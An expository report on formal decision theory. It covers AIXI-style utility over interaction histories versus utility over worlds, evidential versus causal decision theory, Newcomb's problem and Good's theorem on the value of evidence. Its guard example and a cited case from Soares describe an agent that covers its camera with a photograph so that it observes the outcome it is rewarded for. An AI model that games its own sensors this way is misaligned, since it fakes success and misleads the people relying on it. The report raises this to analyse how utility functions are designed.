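# Utility functions over possible worlds and over interaction histories

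## What can an agent's utility function be about?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that is unsure where its actions will lead takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. This rule does not specify what counts as an outcome, but a formal model of an agent must, because a function needs a defined set of inputs. In some models, the inputs are possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, including everything the agent never observes. In others, the inputs are interaction histories, which are records of the agent's own actions and observations.

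In many textbook problems, it makes no difference whether a utility function rates possible worlds or interaction histories. A chess player's record of the moves determines the position on the board, so a function that rates records can rate positions just as well. The choice matters when something important can happen without the agent observing it.

A guard looks after a diamond in a vault and can see it only through a camera. In the evening the guard has time either to lock the vault or to tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens. In the morning it looks at the screen. If it locks the vault, the diamond stays with probability 0.9 and the camera shows whether it is there. If it tapes up the photograph, the diamond stays with probability 0.3 and the camera shows a diamond either way. Which action is better depends on what the guard's utility function takes as its input.

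### The agent model

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment responds with an observation. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) writes the action at time t as aₜ and the observation as oₜ, each from a finite set. The sequence h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) is the interaction history. A policy specifies an action for every interaction history the agent could have. The guard's case has only one cycle, so its history is a pair such as (lock, diamond on screen), and the guard's policy is a single choice of action.

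The environment is whatever produces the observations in response to the actions. Hutter models it as a program, q, on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The agent and environment share two tapes, one for actions and one for observations. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot read. Whatever the agent does not see is on the environment's work tape. For the guard, that includes whether the diamond is still in the vault.

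A deterministic program q and a sequence of actions together determine the observations: q(a₁…aₜ) = o₁…oₜ. The agent does not know which program it is interacting with, so it starts with a prior, ρ(q), the probability it assigns to each program before observing anything. Hibbard represents a random environment as a distribution over deterministic programs, so chance needs no separate treatment.

The guard's odds can come from a prior over three such programs. With probability 0.3, no thief comes and the diamond stays whatever the guard does. With probability 0.6, a thief comes who cannot open a lock, so the diamond stays only if the guard has locked the vault. With probability 0.1, a safecracker comes and takes the diamond whether or not the vault is locked. Locking therefore keeps the diamond with probability 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and taping keeps it with probability 0.3.

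The prior over programs also gives probabilities for histories. The probability of some observations given some actions is the sum of ρ(q) over every program q that would produce those observations in response to those actions. If the guard locks the vault, it sees a diamond with probability 0.9 and an empty vault with probability 0.1. If it tapes up the photograph, all three programs put a diamond on the screen, so it sees a diamond with probability 1.

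### Utility over interaction histories

A function's type signature states what kind of input it accepts and what kind of output it returns. A utility over histories, written u here, accepts an interaction history and returns a number. The expected utility of a policy π is then

Σ ρ(q) · u(the history that π and q produce together),

with the sum running over all programs q. An observation-only version of u ignores the actions. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) works with a function of this sort, whose input is the complete sequence of the agent's perceptions.

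The best-known agent with a utility over histories is AIXI, an ideal reasoner that Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, sets out in a single line. Each percept, the environment's message to AIXI, has two parts: an ordinary observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Rewards may be rare. In chess the environment might send +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. An AIXI that lives for m cycles follows the policy that maximises

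Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · (r₁ + … + rₘ),

where ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits and r₁ to rₘ are the rewards that q returns to that policy. The factor 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the universal prior. It covers every computable environment, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Hutter's own formula plans cycle by cycle, averaging over the next percept and maximising over the next action in turn, much as a game-playing program looks ahead through moves and replies. No computer can carry out the sum over all programs, and he regards AIXI as a formal definition more than an algorithm.

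*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward across environments weighted by the universal prior, though other agents can collect more reward in individual environments.

Hutter defines AIXI's utility as the sum of its future rewards. Each reward is part of a percept, and the agent's history includes every percept, so this is a utility function over histories, u(h) = r₁ + … + rₘ. It is also observation-only, because no action appears in the sum. The contents of the environment's work tape affect it only through the rewards the environment sends.

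The utility function u can measure things other than rewards. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch points out that a modeller can always rewrite a reward system as a utility over histories, and replaces it with a general function of the whole action-perception sequence. Hibbard lists several such functions from earlier work. In this set-up, u scores the history at every step, and the agent adds up the scores, discounting later ones. For a reward learner, u(h) is just the latest reward. A goal-seeking agent gets 1 at the step where its observations show that it has reached the goal, and 0 otherwise. A knowledge-seeking agent assigns higher utility to histories that were less probable, which pushes it towards surprises.

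Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the general version a rigorous form. Their u covers finite histories as well as infinite ones, because some programs under the universal prior eventually stop sending percepts. This can be interpreted as the agent's death, in which case u has to assign a value to lives that end. They also require u to be continuous, meaning that two histories which agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Without this requirement, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses, then pressing one step later is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing. This work greatly widens what an AIXI-like agent can care about, but the input to its utility function is still the agent's own history.

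### Utility over worlds

A utility function over worlds, written U, assigns a number to a complete course of events, whether or not the agent observes it. Russell and Subramanian (1995) define utility this way in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They wanted a standard of rationality that a real machine with limited computing time could meet. In their model, an environment has a set of states, an initial state, a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a perceptual filter that gives what the agent perceives in each state. Running an agent in an environment produces a state history, which is the whole sequence of states the environment passes through. Their utility function assigns a number to each state history. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, the agent's value is the average of these numbers, weighted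 by the probability of each environment.

One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is a machine that scans the address on each letter and routes the letter to a bin. The machine acts on what the scanner reads, but the utility depends on which bins the letters end up in. They also place the utility function outside the agent. It defines the problem the designer has to solve, and the agent's program may not represent it at all. The probabilities in their average are also the designer's. An agent that itself values worlds must contain both U, as its utility function, and its own prior over environments.

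Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, carries the idea over to AIXI. Everything that happens depends on the program the world runs on and on the agent's actions, so those two together can stand for the world, and the utility function becomes U(q, a₁…aₘ). The program alone would not do, because the same program runs differently when the agent acts differently. The expected utility of a policy π is now

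Σ ρ(q) · U(q, the actions that π takes in q).

This looks much like the formula for u, and the difference shows up when one groups the programs by the history they produce. For a history h, AIXI can add up the weights of all the programs that produce h and multiply the total once by the reward sum, because the reward sum is the same for each of them. U may differ between two programs that produce the same history. The multiplication then has to happen program by program, before the addition:

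- with u: u(h) · Σ ρ(q), over the programs q that produce h;
- with U: Σ ρ(q) · U(q, a₁…aₘ), over the same programs.

### Records, courses of events and snapshots

Different works use the words "history" and "state" for different things. An interaction history is the agent's record. A state history in Russell and Subramanian's sense is the whole course of the world, most of which the agent may never observe. Soares (2015) makes the same distinction in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, where he contrasts the "environment history" with the agent's observation history and argues that only the former shows how well an agent has achieved its goals. His environment history consists of a Turing machine and the actions and observations, which together determine the rest of the world's course. Hutter, however, uses "state" for the agent's record so far, and calls AIXI's state space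 "the space of complete histories".

A state can also be a snapshot of the world at one time. This is the usual sense in partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning for agents that see only part of their surroundings. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* extends that model and sorts utility functions by whether they are defined over environmental states, observations, actions or the agent's internal states. A machine that wants paperclips rates environmental states by the number of paperclips in them. An agent that plays a video game for the score on the screen rates observations. A "twitch-bot", which has no sensors and values only its own twitching, rates actions.

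A utility function over snapshots can express fewer preferences than one over worlds. Suppose the diamond's owner wants it never to have left the vault. If a thief takes it for a night and returns it before dawn, the morning snapshot is the same as if there had been no thief, so a function of that snapshot must give both cases the same number. A sum of nightly scores can distinguish these cases, but it cannot express a preference in which the owner minds the diamond being gone on any two consecutive nights more than on any two non-consecutive nights. To express that, the modeller would have to include a record of earlier nights in the state or define U over the whole course of events, as this report does from here on.

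### The guard's two answers

A world determines the interaction history within it, since the program and the actions determine the observations, but a history does not always determine the world. The guard has three possible environments and two possible actions, which makes six worlds but only three histories, so some worlds share a history.

| Environment and its prior probability | If the guard locks the vault | If the guard tapes up the photograph |
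|---|---|---|
| No thief (0.3) | Diamond stays, screen shows diamond | Diamond stays, screen shows diamond |
| Thief who cannot open locks (0.6) | Diamond stays, screen shows diamond | Diamond gone, screen shows diamond |
| Safecracker (0.1) | Diamond gone, screen shows empty vault | Diamond gone, screen shows diamond |
| Expected utility, 1 for seeing a diamond | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1 |
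| Expected utility, 1 for the diamond being there | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 | 0.3 |

A guard with utility 1 for seeing a diamond and 0 otherwise prefers the photograph, which has expected utility 1, to the lock, which has 0.9. A guard with utility 1 for the diamond being in the vault and 0 otherwise prefers the lock, with expected utility 0.9, to the photograph, with 0.3. The two guards have the same beliefs and available actions. They agree on the value of locking because the camera shows whether the diamond is in the vault when the door is locked. They disagree only because they assign different utilities to the two worlds in which the diamond is gone but the photograph is still on the screen. These worlds have a total probability of 0.7 if the guard chooses the photograph.

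The example resembles one in Soares, where an agent receives reward only when its video stream shows smiling human faces, and it puts a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. In both cases the utility function depends only on the camera's input. The guard's full interaction history also records its actions, so a utility function over histories can rate (tape, diamond on screen) below (lock, diamond on screen), which an observation-only one cannot do. But even the full history does not determine whether the diamond is there. After taping, the guard has the same history in all three environments, so a guard that cares about the diamond can only weight the worlds consistent with that history by their probability.

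## How does an agent that values worlds choose from what it has observed?

An agent that values worlds never observes a whole one, so it has to weight the worlds it might be in by their probability. Let E be its total evidence, meaning everything it has learned. In the agent model above, E is the interaction history so far. The agent takes the action a that maximises

Σ P(w | E, a) · U(w),

with the sum running over all worlds w. P(w | E, a) is the probability of w given the evidence and the action under consideration.

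In this formula, the agent values worlds and conditions on the history only to determine how much weight each world gets. New evidence can therefore change which action is best without changing U.

When worlds run on programs, conditioning on observations is simple. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* expresses the agent's knowledge as one equation, which states that the environment returned the observations so far in response to the actions so far. The agent discards every program that would have returned different observations, then rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. Mennen notes in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* that rescaling divides every action's score by the same number, so the agent would make the same choice without it.

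Suppose the guard reads a police bulletin before evening. The bulletin always carries a warning when a safecracker is about, and it carries a false alarm in one in nine of the other cases. A safecracker had prior probability 0.1, and a false alarm had 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, so if today's bulletin carries a warning, the guard now thinks a safecracker is as likely as not. The probability that locking the vault will keep the diamond safe falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but the guard cares about the diamond as much as before.

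### Choices over many steps

An agent with several actions ahead of it cannot score the next one without working out what it will do afterwards. Backward induction deals with this by starting at the end:

1. Give each complete history h the expected utility of the world given h, which is Σ P(q | h) · U(q, a₁…aₘ) over the programs q.
2. Step back over the last observation. The value of the last action is the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by the probability of each observation.
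3. Step back over the last action. The value of the history at that point is the value of the best action available.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they reach the present.

Mennen writes the whole procedure for AIXI's prior in one line:

max Σ max Σ … max Σ [ Σ U(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q)) ].

The maxima run over actions, and the sums between them run over observations. The sum in brackets runs over the programs that return those observations in response to those actions.

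For example, suppose that in the afternoon the guard can either read the bulletin or ignore it. In the evening it now has a third option, taking the diamond to a bank, where no thief can reach it. The owner would rather have the diamond at hand, so U is 1 if the diamond is in the vault, 0.8 if it is at the bank and 0 if it is gone.

Start with the complete histories that contain a warning. If the guard tapes up the photograph, the screen shows a diamond, but the diamond is there only if no thief came, which has probability 1/6 after a warning. That history is worth 1/6. If the guard takes the diamond to the bank, the screen shows an empty vault and the history is worth 0.8. Averaging over what the screen may show gives the value of each evening action:

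| Evening action | After a warning | After no warning | Bulletin unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the vault | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Take the diamond to the bank | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tape up the photograph | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.3 |

The guard would go to the bank after a warning and lock the vault otherwise. A warning has probability 0.2, so reading the bulletin is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.96, compared with 0.9 for ignoring it.

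In step 2, the universal prior's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop sending percepts. Besides interpreting the missing probability as death, Wyeth and Hutter consider treating it as total ignorance about what comes next. For this they use a Choquet integral, a generalised average from the theory of imprecise probability.

In this procedure, U applies only to complete courses of events. Many models in AI instead add up the utilities of individual stages, as AIXI does with its rewards. Schwarz, in *Aggregating utility across time*, objects that such sums give strange results when a choice affects how many stages there will be. A long life of eleven stages worth 1 each has a higher total than a short life of one stage worth 10. If every stage is worth 2 less, the short life has the higher total, 8 against −11, although moving the zero point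 of a utility function is supposed to make no difference. He concludes that the agent should assign a single utility to the whole sequence.

Step 3 assumes that the agent will later take the best action. Schwarz thinks an agent should treat its future self as it would another agent, and so be uncertain about its own later choices. Mennen gives an example in which a little self-doubt changes the plan. An agent outputs a, b or c at every step. Outputting a forever is worth 1, outputting the first b at step n is worth 1 − 1/n, and outputting c before any b is worth −1,000. An agent that trusts itself outputs a forever. If it expects a one-in-ten-million chance of outputting c by mistake at each later step, then from about step 100 the expected loss from waiting another step is greater than the gain, and the agent should output b.

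### How the action enters the probability

The guard's choice of action is not evidence about which thief is coming. In some problems, though, an agent's action is evidence about something the action cannot affect, and decision theorists disagree about what P(w | E, a) should be in such cases.

The oldest approach, Leonard Savage's decision theory, avoids the problem by having the agent describe its situation using states whose probabilities do not depend on what it does. The state and the action together determine the outcome. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student who chooses the wrong states. She uses "will pass" and "won't pass", notices that not studying is more fun in either case, and concludes that she shouldn't study. Her reasoning fails because studying changes the probability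 of passing.

Richard Jeffrey's theory lets the probabilities vary with the act. Armendt gives its formula as

V(A) = Σ P(Cᵢ | A) · V(A & Cᵢ),

where A is an act and the Cᵢ are its possible consequences. (Jeffrey assigns utilities to propositions, of which a complete world is the most specific kind.) Say the student passes with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without, and failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without. Studying then comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

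Jeffrey's approach is evidential decision theory, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises as "Choose the action with the best news value". The theory needs no model of causes. One could estimate the probabilities by watching similar agents face the same decision and noting what they observed, what they did and how it turned out.

Causal decision theorists object that an agent should not aim at good news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out that one toss of a coin of unknown bias is evidence about the next toss but has no effect on it. On the causal view, the agent should weight worlds by what its action would bring about. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) formalises this with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects.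 The graph contains a hidden state s, which may influence both the agent's action a and what happens next. Conditioning on the action lets the agent reason back along the arrow from s to a. Intervening, written do(a), deletes that arrow and sets the action directly.

If the hidden state and the action together determine the world, the two versions of the rule are:

- evidential: Σ P(s | E, a) · U(s, a);
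- causal: Σ P(s | E) · U(s, a).

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes the same point with a single expected-utility formula in which the observations are fixed and only the link between action and outcome is open to interpretation. The paper also introduces a third interpretation of that link, which keeps the causal theorist's "what would happen if" conditionals but differs from the causal theorist's view on which ones the agent should consider.

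David Lewis's form of the causal rule resembles the agent model used so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes his states as "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. A program q is similar, since it determines what would follow from any sequence of actions. The prior ρ(q) also does not vary with the action, so Savage, Jeffrey and Lewis would all give the guard the same advice.

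### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the theories disagree comes from the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

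Everitt and colleagues give the opaque box an even prior chance of being full. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and utility equal to dollars, the figures are:

| Choice | P(full given the choice) | Evidential value | P(full) | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | 0.99 | 990,000 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.01 | 11,000 | 0.5 | 501,000 |

Both agents have the same U and the same evidence, yet they disagree by a wide margin. They would still disagree if the predictor were less accurate, because evidential decision theory favours taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory favours taking both at any level of accuracy and with any prior, because taking both adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

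Schwarz's chapter includes an argument for taking both boxes in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. She will recommend taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. The agent knows this without hearing from her, so it seems odd not to follow her advice. The usual reply is that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, and people who take both rarely do. Causal theorists answer that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but flying business class doesn't make them rich. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

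The evidential rule looks worse in a second case, where half of all agents carry a parasite that attracts them to cats. Infected agents pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to an agent's utility and infection subtracts 10. Since petting suggests infection, an evidential agent values petting at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it abstains, even though abstaining doesn't change whether it is infected. A causal agent values petting at −4 and abstaining at −5, so it pets the kitten.

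Evidential theorists have a defence that depends on what E includes. If the parasite works by causing a desire to pet cats, an agent that notices the desire already has evidence of infection. Petting the kitten then adds no further evidence, so P(s | E, a) equals P(s | E) and the evidential agent pets the kitten too. Schwarz's chapter presents this "tickle defence" for a similar case about smoking. The defence works only if the agent can observe whatever links the parasite to its choice.

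### Conditioning on the next action or on the whole policy

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to agents that act many times. Their agent has a model μ that gives probabilities to the hidden state, to percepts and also to the agent's own actions. The model must give every action some positive probability, because an agent cannot condition on an event of probability zero. Each percept e has a utility u(e), and the agent cares about the total up to the end of a fixed lifetime. After a history h, the value of an action a under a policy π is

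V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | …) · (u(e) + V(h, a, e)),

with the sum running over the next percept e. The last term is the value of carrying on with π. What replaces the dots depends on the theory:

- action-evidential: μ(e | h, a), conditioning on the history and the next action;
- policy-evidential: μ(e | h, a, π from the next step on), conditioning also on everything the agent would do later;
- causal: μ(e | h, do(a)), intervening on the next action.

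Each agent adopts an optimal, time-consistent policy, meaning that at every later point the agent still prefers the action the policy prescribes.

Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities for the next percept as intervening on the next action, so the causal theory has only one version. Intervening on a later action gives no evidence about the present. However, all three agents treat their past actions as evidence about the hidden state.

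The two evidential agents choose differently when the kitten problem gets an earlier step, in which the agent can pay 4 for a doctor to remove any parasite. If it skips the doctor, a healthy agent is certain to meet a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten with probability 0.2. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet it. The action-evidential agent does not count this refusal as evidence until it happens. It values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, which is worse than paying the fee, so it goes. The policy-evidential agent counts its policy of refusing as evidence from the start, even though it may never meet a kitten. This lowers its probability of infection from 0.5 to about 0.35. It therefore values skipping the doctor at about −3.5, which is better than paying the fee, so it doesn't go.

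One variation of Newcomb's problem adds a step before the prediction, in which the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs. The fine makes taking one box its best choice, the predictor foresees this, and the agent nets $700,000, compared with an expected $501,000 without the contract. Both evidential agents expect to take one box anyway, so they don't sign.

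In another variation, the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents prefer not to, even though looking is free. Once they saw the contents, they would take both boxes, because their choice would no longer be evidence about whether the million is there. The action-evidential agent values looking and then taking both boxes at $501,000, and taking one box without looking at $990,000. The policy of looking and then taking one box regardless of the contents also has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, but it is not time consistent. The causal agent is indifferent to looking and takes both boxes either way.

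Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by whether the agent "wins", meaning that it gets the most utility. They find neither theory satisfactory, because they count taking one box as winning Newcomb's problem and petting as winning the kitten problem. However, they seem to use a different comparison in each case. Agents that take one box do better on average than agents that take both, but agents that leave the kitten alone also do better on average than agents that pet it (−2 versus −7). If the hidden state is held fixed instead, petting the kitten wins, and so does taking both boxes. Defending both verdicts requires a reason to treat a prediction of the agent's reasoning differently from a parasite that influences it, and causal graphs of this kind do not provide one. Everitt and colleagues note that their models leave out logical connections, such as the one between an agent and an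 opponent running the same source code.

The causal agent's choices also depend on how the modeller describes the uncertainty. Everitt and colleagues show that the modeller can merge all the hidden states into one and treat the remaining uncertainty as chance, without changing the probability of any history. The evidential agents behave as before, but the causal agent now behaves like the action-evidential one, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The paper gives no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

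The backward induction needs one adjustment when a causal agent's utilities attach to worlds instead of percepts. When the agent values a complete history in step 1, it must exclude its last action from the evidence about the hidden state. Suppose a causal agent cares about whether it is infected but will never find out. If it pets the kitten and then values the resulting history by ordinary conditioning, it treats the petting as evidence of infection and gets the same value as the evidential agent, −7.

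## Why should the choice use all the evidence the agent has?

The choice rule conditions on the agent's total evidence, E, but the agent could condition on less. After reading the warning about a safecracker, the guard could ignore it and still estimate a 0.9 chance that the diamond will stay in the locked vault. That estimate would still be correct relative to the evidence the guard had used. Conditioning on all of E therefore needs a justification.

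Carnap (1947), in *On the application of inductive logic*, required anyone who applies a theory of probability to a real case to use all the available evidence. He repeated the requirement in a 1950 book, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* he regarded it as part of the methodology of induction. His inductive logic gives the probability of a hypothesis relative to any evidence, so the choice of evidence has to come from outside the logic. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, states the requirement as a rule that one should conditionalise one's degrees of belief on one's total evidence.

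Patrick Suppes objected, in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, that deductive logic doesn't require people to use all their evidence. A conclusion that follows from some of a person's premises still follows when they add the rest, but a probability can rise or fall with each addition.

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 what could justify the requirement to use all the evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact plus everything else the bettor knows. If probability is a logical relation between statements, as Carnap held, both probabilities are correct. Everyone would rather base the bet on the second, but the logical relation does not explain why.

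### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in a 1967 note. He proved that an agent that makes a free observation before choosing never has lower expected utility than one that chooses immediately.

Suppose the agent must pick an act a, with utility U(s, a) in state s, and can first make an observation that will have exactly one of several results e. The proof runs as follows:

1. Choosing now is worth max Σ P(s) · U(s, a), where the maximum is over acts and the sum over states.
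2. After a result e, the best act is worth max Σ P(s | e) · U(s, a). The agent doesn't yet know which result it will get, so observing first is worth the average of these maxima, weighted by P(e).
3. P(e) · P(s | e) is the probability of s and e together. Write g(e, a) for Σ P(s and e) · U(s, a), the part of act a's expected utility that comes from cases with result e. Observing first is then worth Σ max g(e, a), which takes the best act for each result and adds up.
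4. P(s) is the sum of P(s and e) over the results. Choosing now is therefore worth max Σ g(e, a), which adds up first and then takes the best act.
5. Let a* be the best act without the observation. For every result e, the best act has a g at least as large as g(e, a*). Adding these inequalities over the results gives the theorem.

Step 5 works because an agent that observes first can still do a* whatever it sees. The two values are equal only if a single act is best after every result with positive probability.

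For example, say state 1 has probability 0.6 and state 2 has 0.4. Act A pays 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, B pays 10 in state 2 and nothing in state 1, and C pays 7 in both. A free test identifies the state correctly 80% of the time, whichever state it is. The values of g are:

| Result of the test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "State 1" (probability 0.56) | 4.8 | 0.8 | 3.92 |
| "State 2" (probability 0.44) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.08 |
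| Total, without the test | 6 | 4 | 7 |

Without the test, the agent takes the largest total, which is C's 7. With it, the agent takes the largest number in each row, A's 4.8 and B's 3.2, which add up to 8. If the test were right only 60% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose C after either result. A result of "state 1" would raise that state's probability to about 0.69, making A worth 6.9, which is still less than C's 7.

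The theorem is about the average result, calculated with the agent's own probabilities before it looks at the evidence, so evidence may not help on a particular occasion. One time in five, the 80% test is wrong and the agent gets nothing, when it could have had 7.

### Ramsey's curve and Hosiasson's bets

Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, proved a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages from the 1920s, which stayed unpublished for about sixty years. He let φ(p) be the value of the best action for an agent that gives some proposition probability p, and showed that φ curves upwards. Evidence moves the agent to a higher or a lower probability, and those two average out to p. Because φ curves upwards, the best action is worth more on average after the evidence than before it.

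In the example with three acts, φ is flat at 7 between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, where C is best, and rises on either side. The 80% test moves p from 0.6 to either 0.86 or 0.27, where the best acts are worth 8.57 and 7.27. The straight line between those two points has height 8 at p = 0.6, 1 more than φ. Ramsey's curve has no flat stretch, because his agent can adjust its action by small amounts. For such an agent, any evidence that changes p is worth something.

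Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published two related arguments in 1931, which Torsell reconstructs. Both concern a series of bets on the same kind of event. The first assumes that the bettor's probabilities equal the actual frequencies, and concludes that a bettor with more information actually ends up with at least as much as one with less. For example, if the choice between A, B and C came up 100 times and the frequencies matched the probabilities, the total would be 800 with the test and 700 without it. The second argument drops this assumption and compares expected gains, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities, as Good later did.

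### Evidence the agent already has

Good's theorem is about whether to make a new observation, whereas Carnap's requirement is about evidence the agent already has. Good replied that stored evidence is a kind of record and that consulting a record is an observation, so by the theorem the agent should consult it as long as doing so takes almost no time or effort. Graves (1989) thinks the two questions need separate treatment, because using evidence the agent already has involves a single time, while assessing evidence it could acquire involves what it will believe later.

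An agent that has already taken in the evidence doesn't need Good's theorem to justify using it. By its current probabilities, the act with the highest expected utility is at least as good as whatever act a smaller body of evidence would recommend. But an agent that had ignored the evidence could say the same about its own choice, by its own probabilities. Good's theorem shows that using the evidence is also favoured by the probabilities the agent has before it looks. If one of the theorem's conditions fails, using the evidence can be better by the agent's later probabilities but worse by its earlier ones.

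### Where the theorem fails

The most obvious condition is that the evidence must be free. The 80% test is worth 1, so an agent that pays 1.5 for it can expect 6.5, which is less than C yields without the test. Suppes pointed out that statisticians often ignore part of their data when estimating the parameters of a random process, because using all of it is too unwieldy. He took this as a sign that something is wrong with Carnap's ideal. Good's theorem already allows for this practice, since evidence that takes extra work to use isn't free.

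Always taking free evidence can be a mistake if the evidence never runs out. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes an agent that can always get more free information and can postpone its decision for any finite time. If it always takes the information, it never acts. The theorem compares choosing now with observing and then choosing, so it doesn't apply to an agent that never stops observing.

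The observation must also not change the states or the payoffs, because the proof uses the same U(s, a) before and after it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it is useless when he needs it. Having the evidence can also change what other people do. For example, an insurer might cover someone who has never taken a genetic test but refuse the same person after a bad result.

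For the theorem to hold, the agent must expect to use the evidence well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that his captor is about to give him a mindworm, which will make him update on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, so he has good reason not to look. Ulysses has the same problem with the sirens, because he expects their song to convince him that the rocks are harmless. Skyrms's general condition is that, on the supposition that it will later give a proposition probability p, the agent should now give that proposition probability p. Ulysses violates this, since he thinks the rocks are dangerous even supposing that he will later think them safe. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds whenever this condition does, even if the agent can't put what it learned into words. Good's version assumes more, including that the agent can tell which result it has received.

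#### When looking is evidence about the state

The theorem fails in another way for evidential decision theory. The agents in the last section, for example, refuse a free look into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz examines a case of this kind to find where the proof goes wrong. Step 2 weights each result by the probability the agent gives it before deciding whether to look. Suppose the agent is sure that it will decline the look and take one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent gives probability 0.99 to the opaque box being full. With these weights, looking and then taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is more than the $990,000 for taking one box unseen. But an evidential agent that supposes it will look, and so take both boxes, should expect to find the opaque box empty, so the proof uses the wrong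 weights for this agent. Causal decision theory keeps the weights fixed, and Skyrms proves that the theorem holds for it, provided that the evidence is free and does nothing except inform the agent about the state.

#### Probabilities that don't add up over infinitely many results

Step 4 splits each prior probability into parts, one for each result, and adds the parts up again. With infinitely many results, this requires countable additivity, the axiom that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Some theorists accept only finite additivity, which allows a lottery over all the positive integers in which every number has probability zero, although some number is certain to win.

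*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2008) shows that an agent with merely finitely additive probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence. For example, suppose a machine prints a positive integer. With probability 1/2 it is an ordinary machine, which prints n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and with probability 1/2 it runs the infinite lottery. The agent can accept a bet that wins 1 if the machine is ordinary and loses 3 if it isn't. Before seeing the number, the agent values the bet at 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and turns it down. Any number it then sees had some chance of coming from the ordinary machine and zero chance of coming from the lottery, so the agent becomes certain that the machine is ordinary and accepts. Before looking, the agent therefore values looking at −1 and not looking at 0.

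One can treat this as a reason to keep countable additivity. If an agent rejects the bet now but knows it will accept it after any result, its probabilities seem flawed.

#### Preferences that give extra weight to bad outcomes

The most discussed exception comes from Lara Buchak, who thinks that a rational agent may care about risk in a way that expected utility theory forbids. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) sets out her rule. The value of an option is the utility of its worst outcome, plus each step up in utility to the next-worst outcome multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of getting that next outcome or a better one. This is ordinary expected utility when r(x) = x. If r(x) = x² instead, the improvements count for less and the worst outcome for more.

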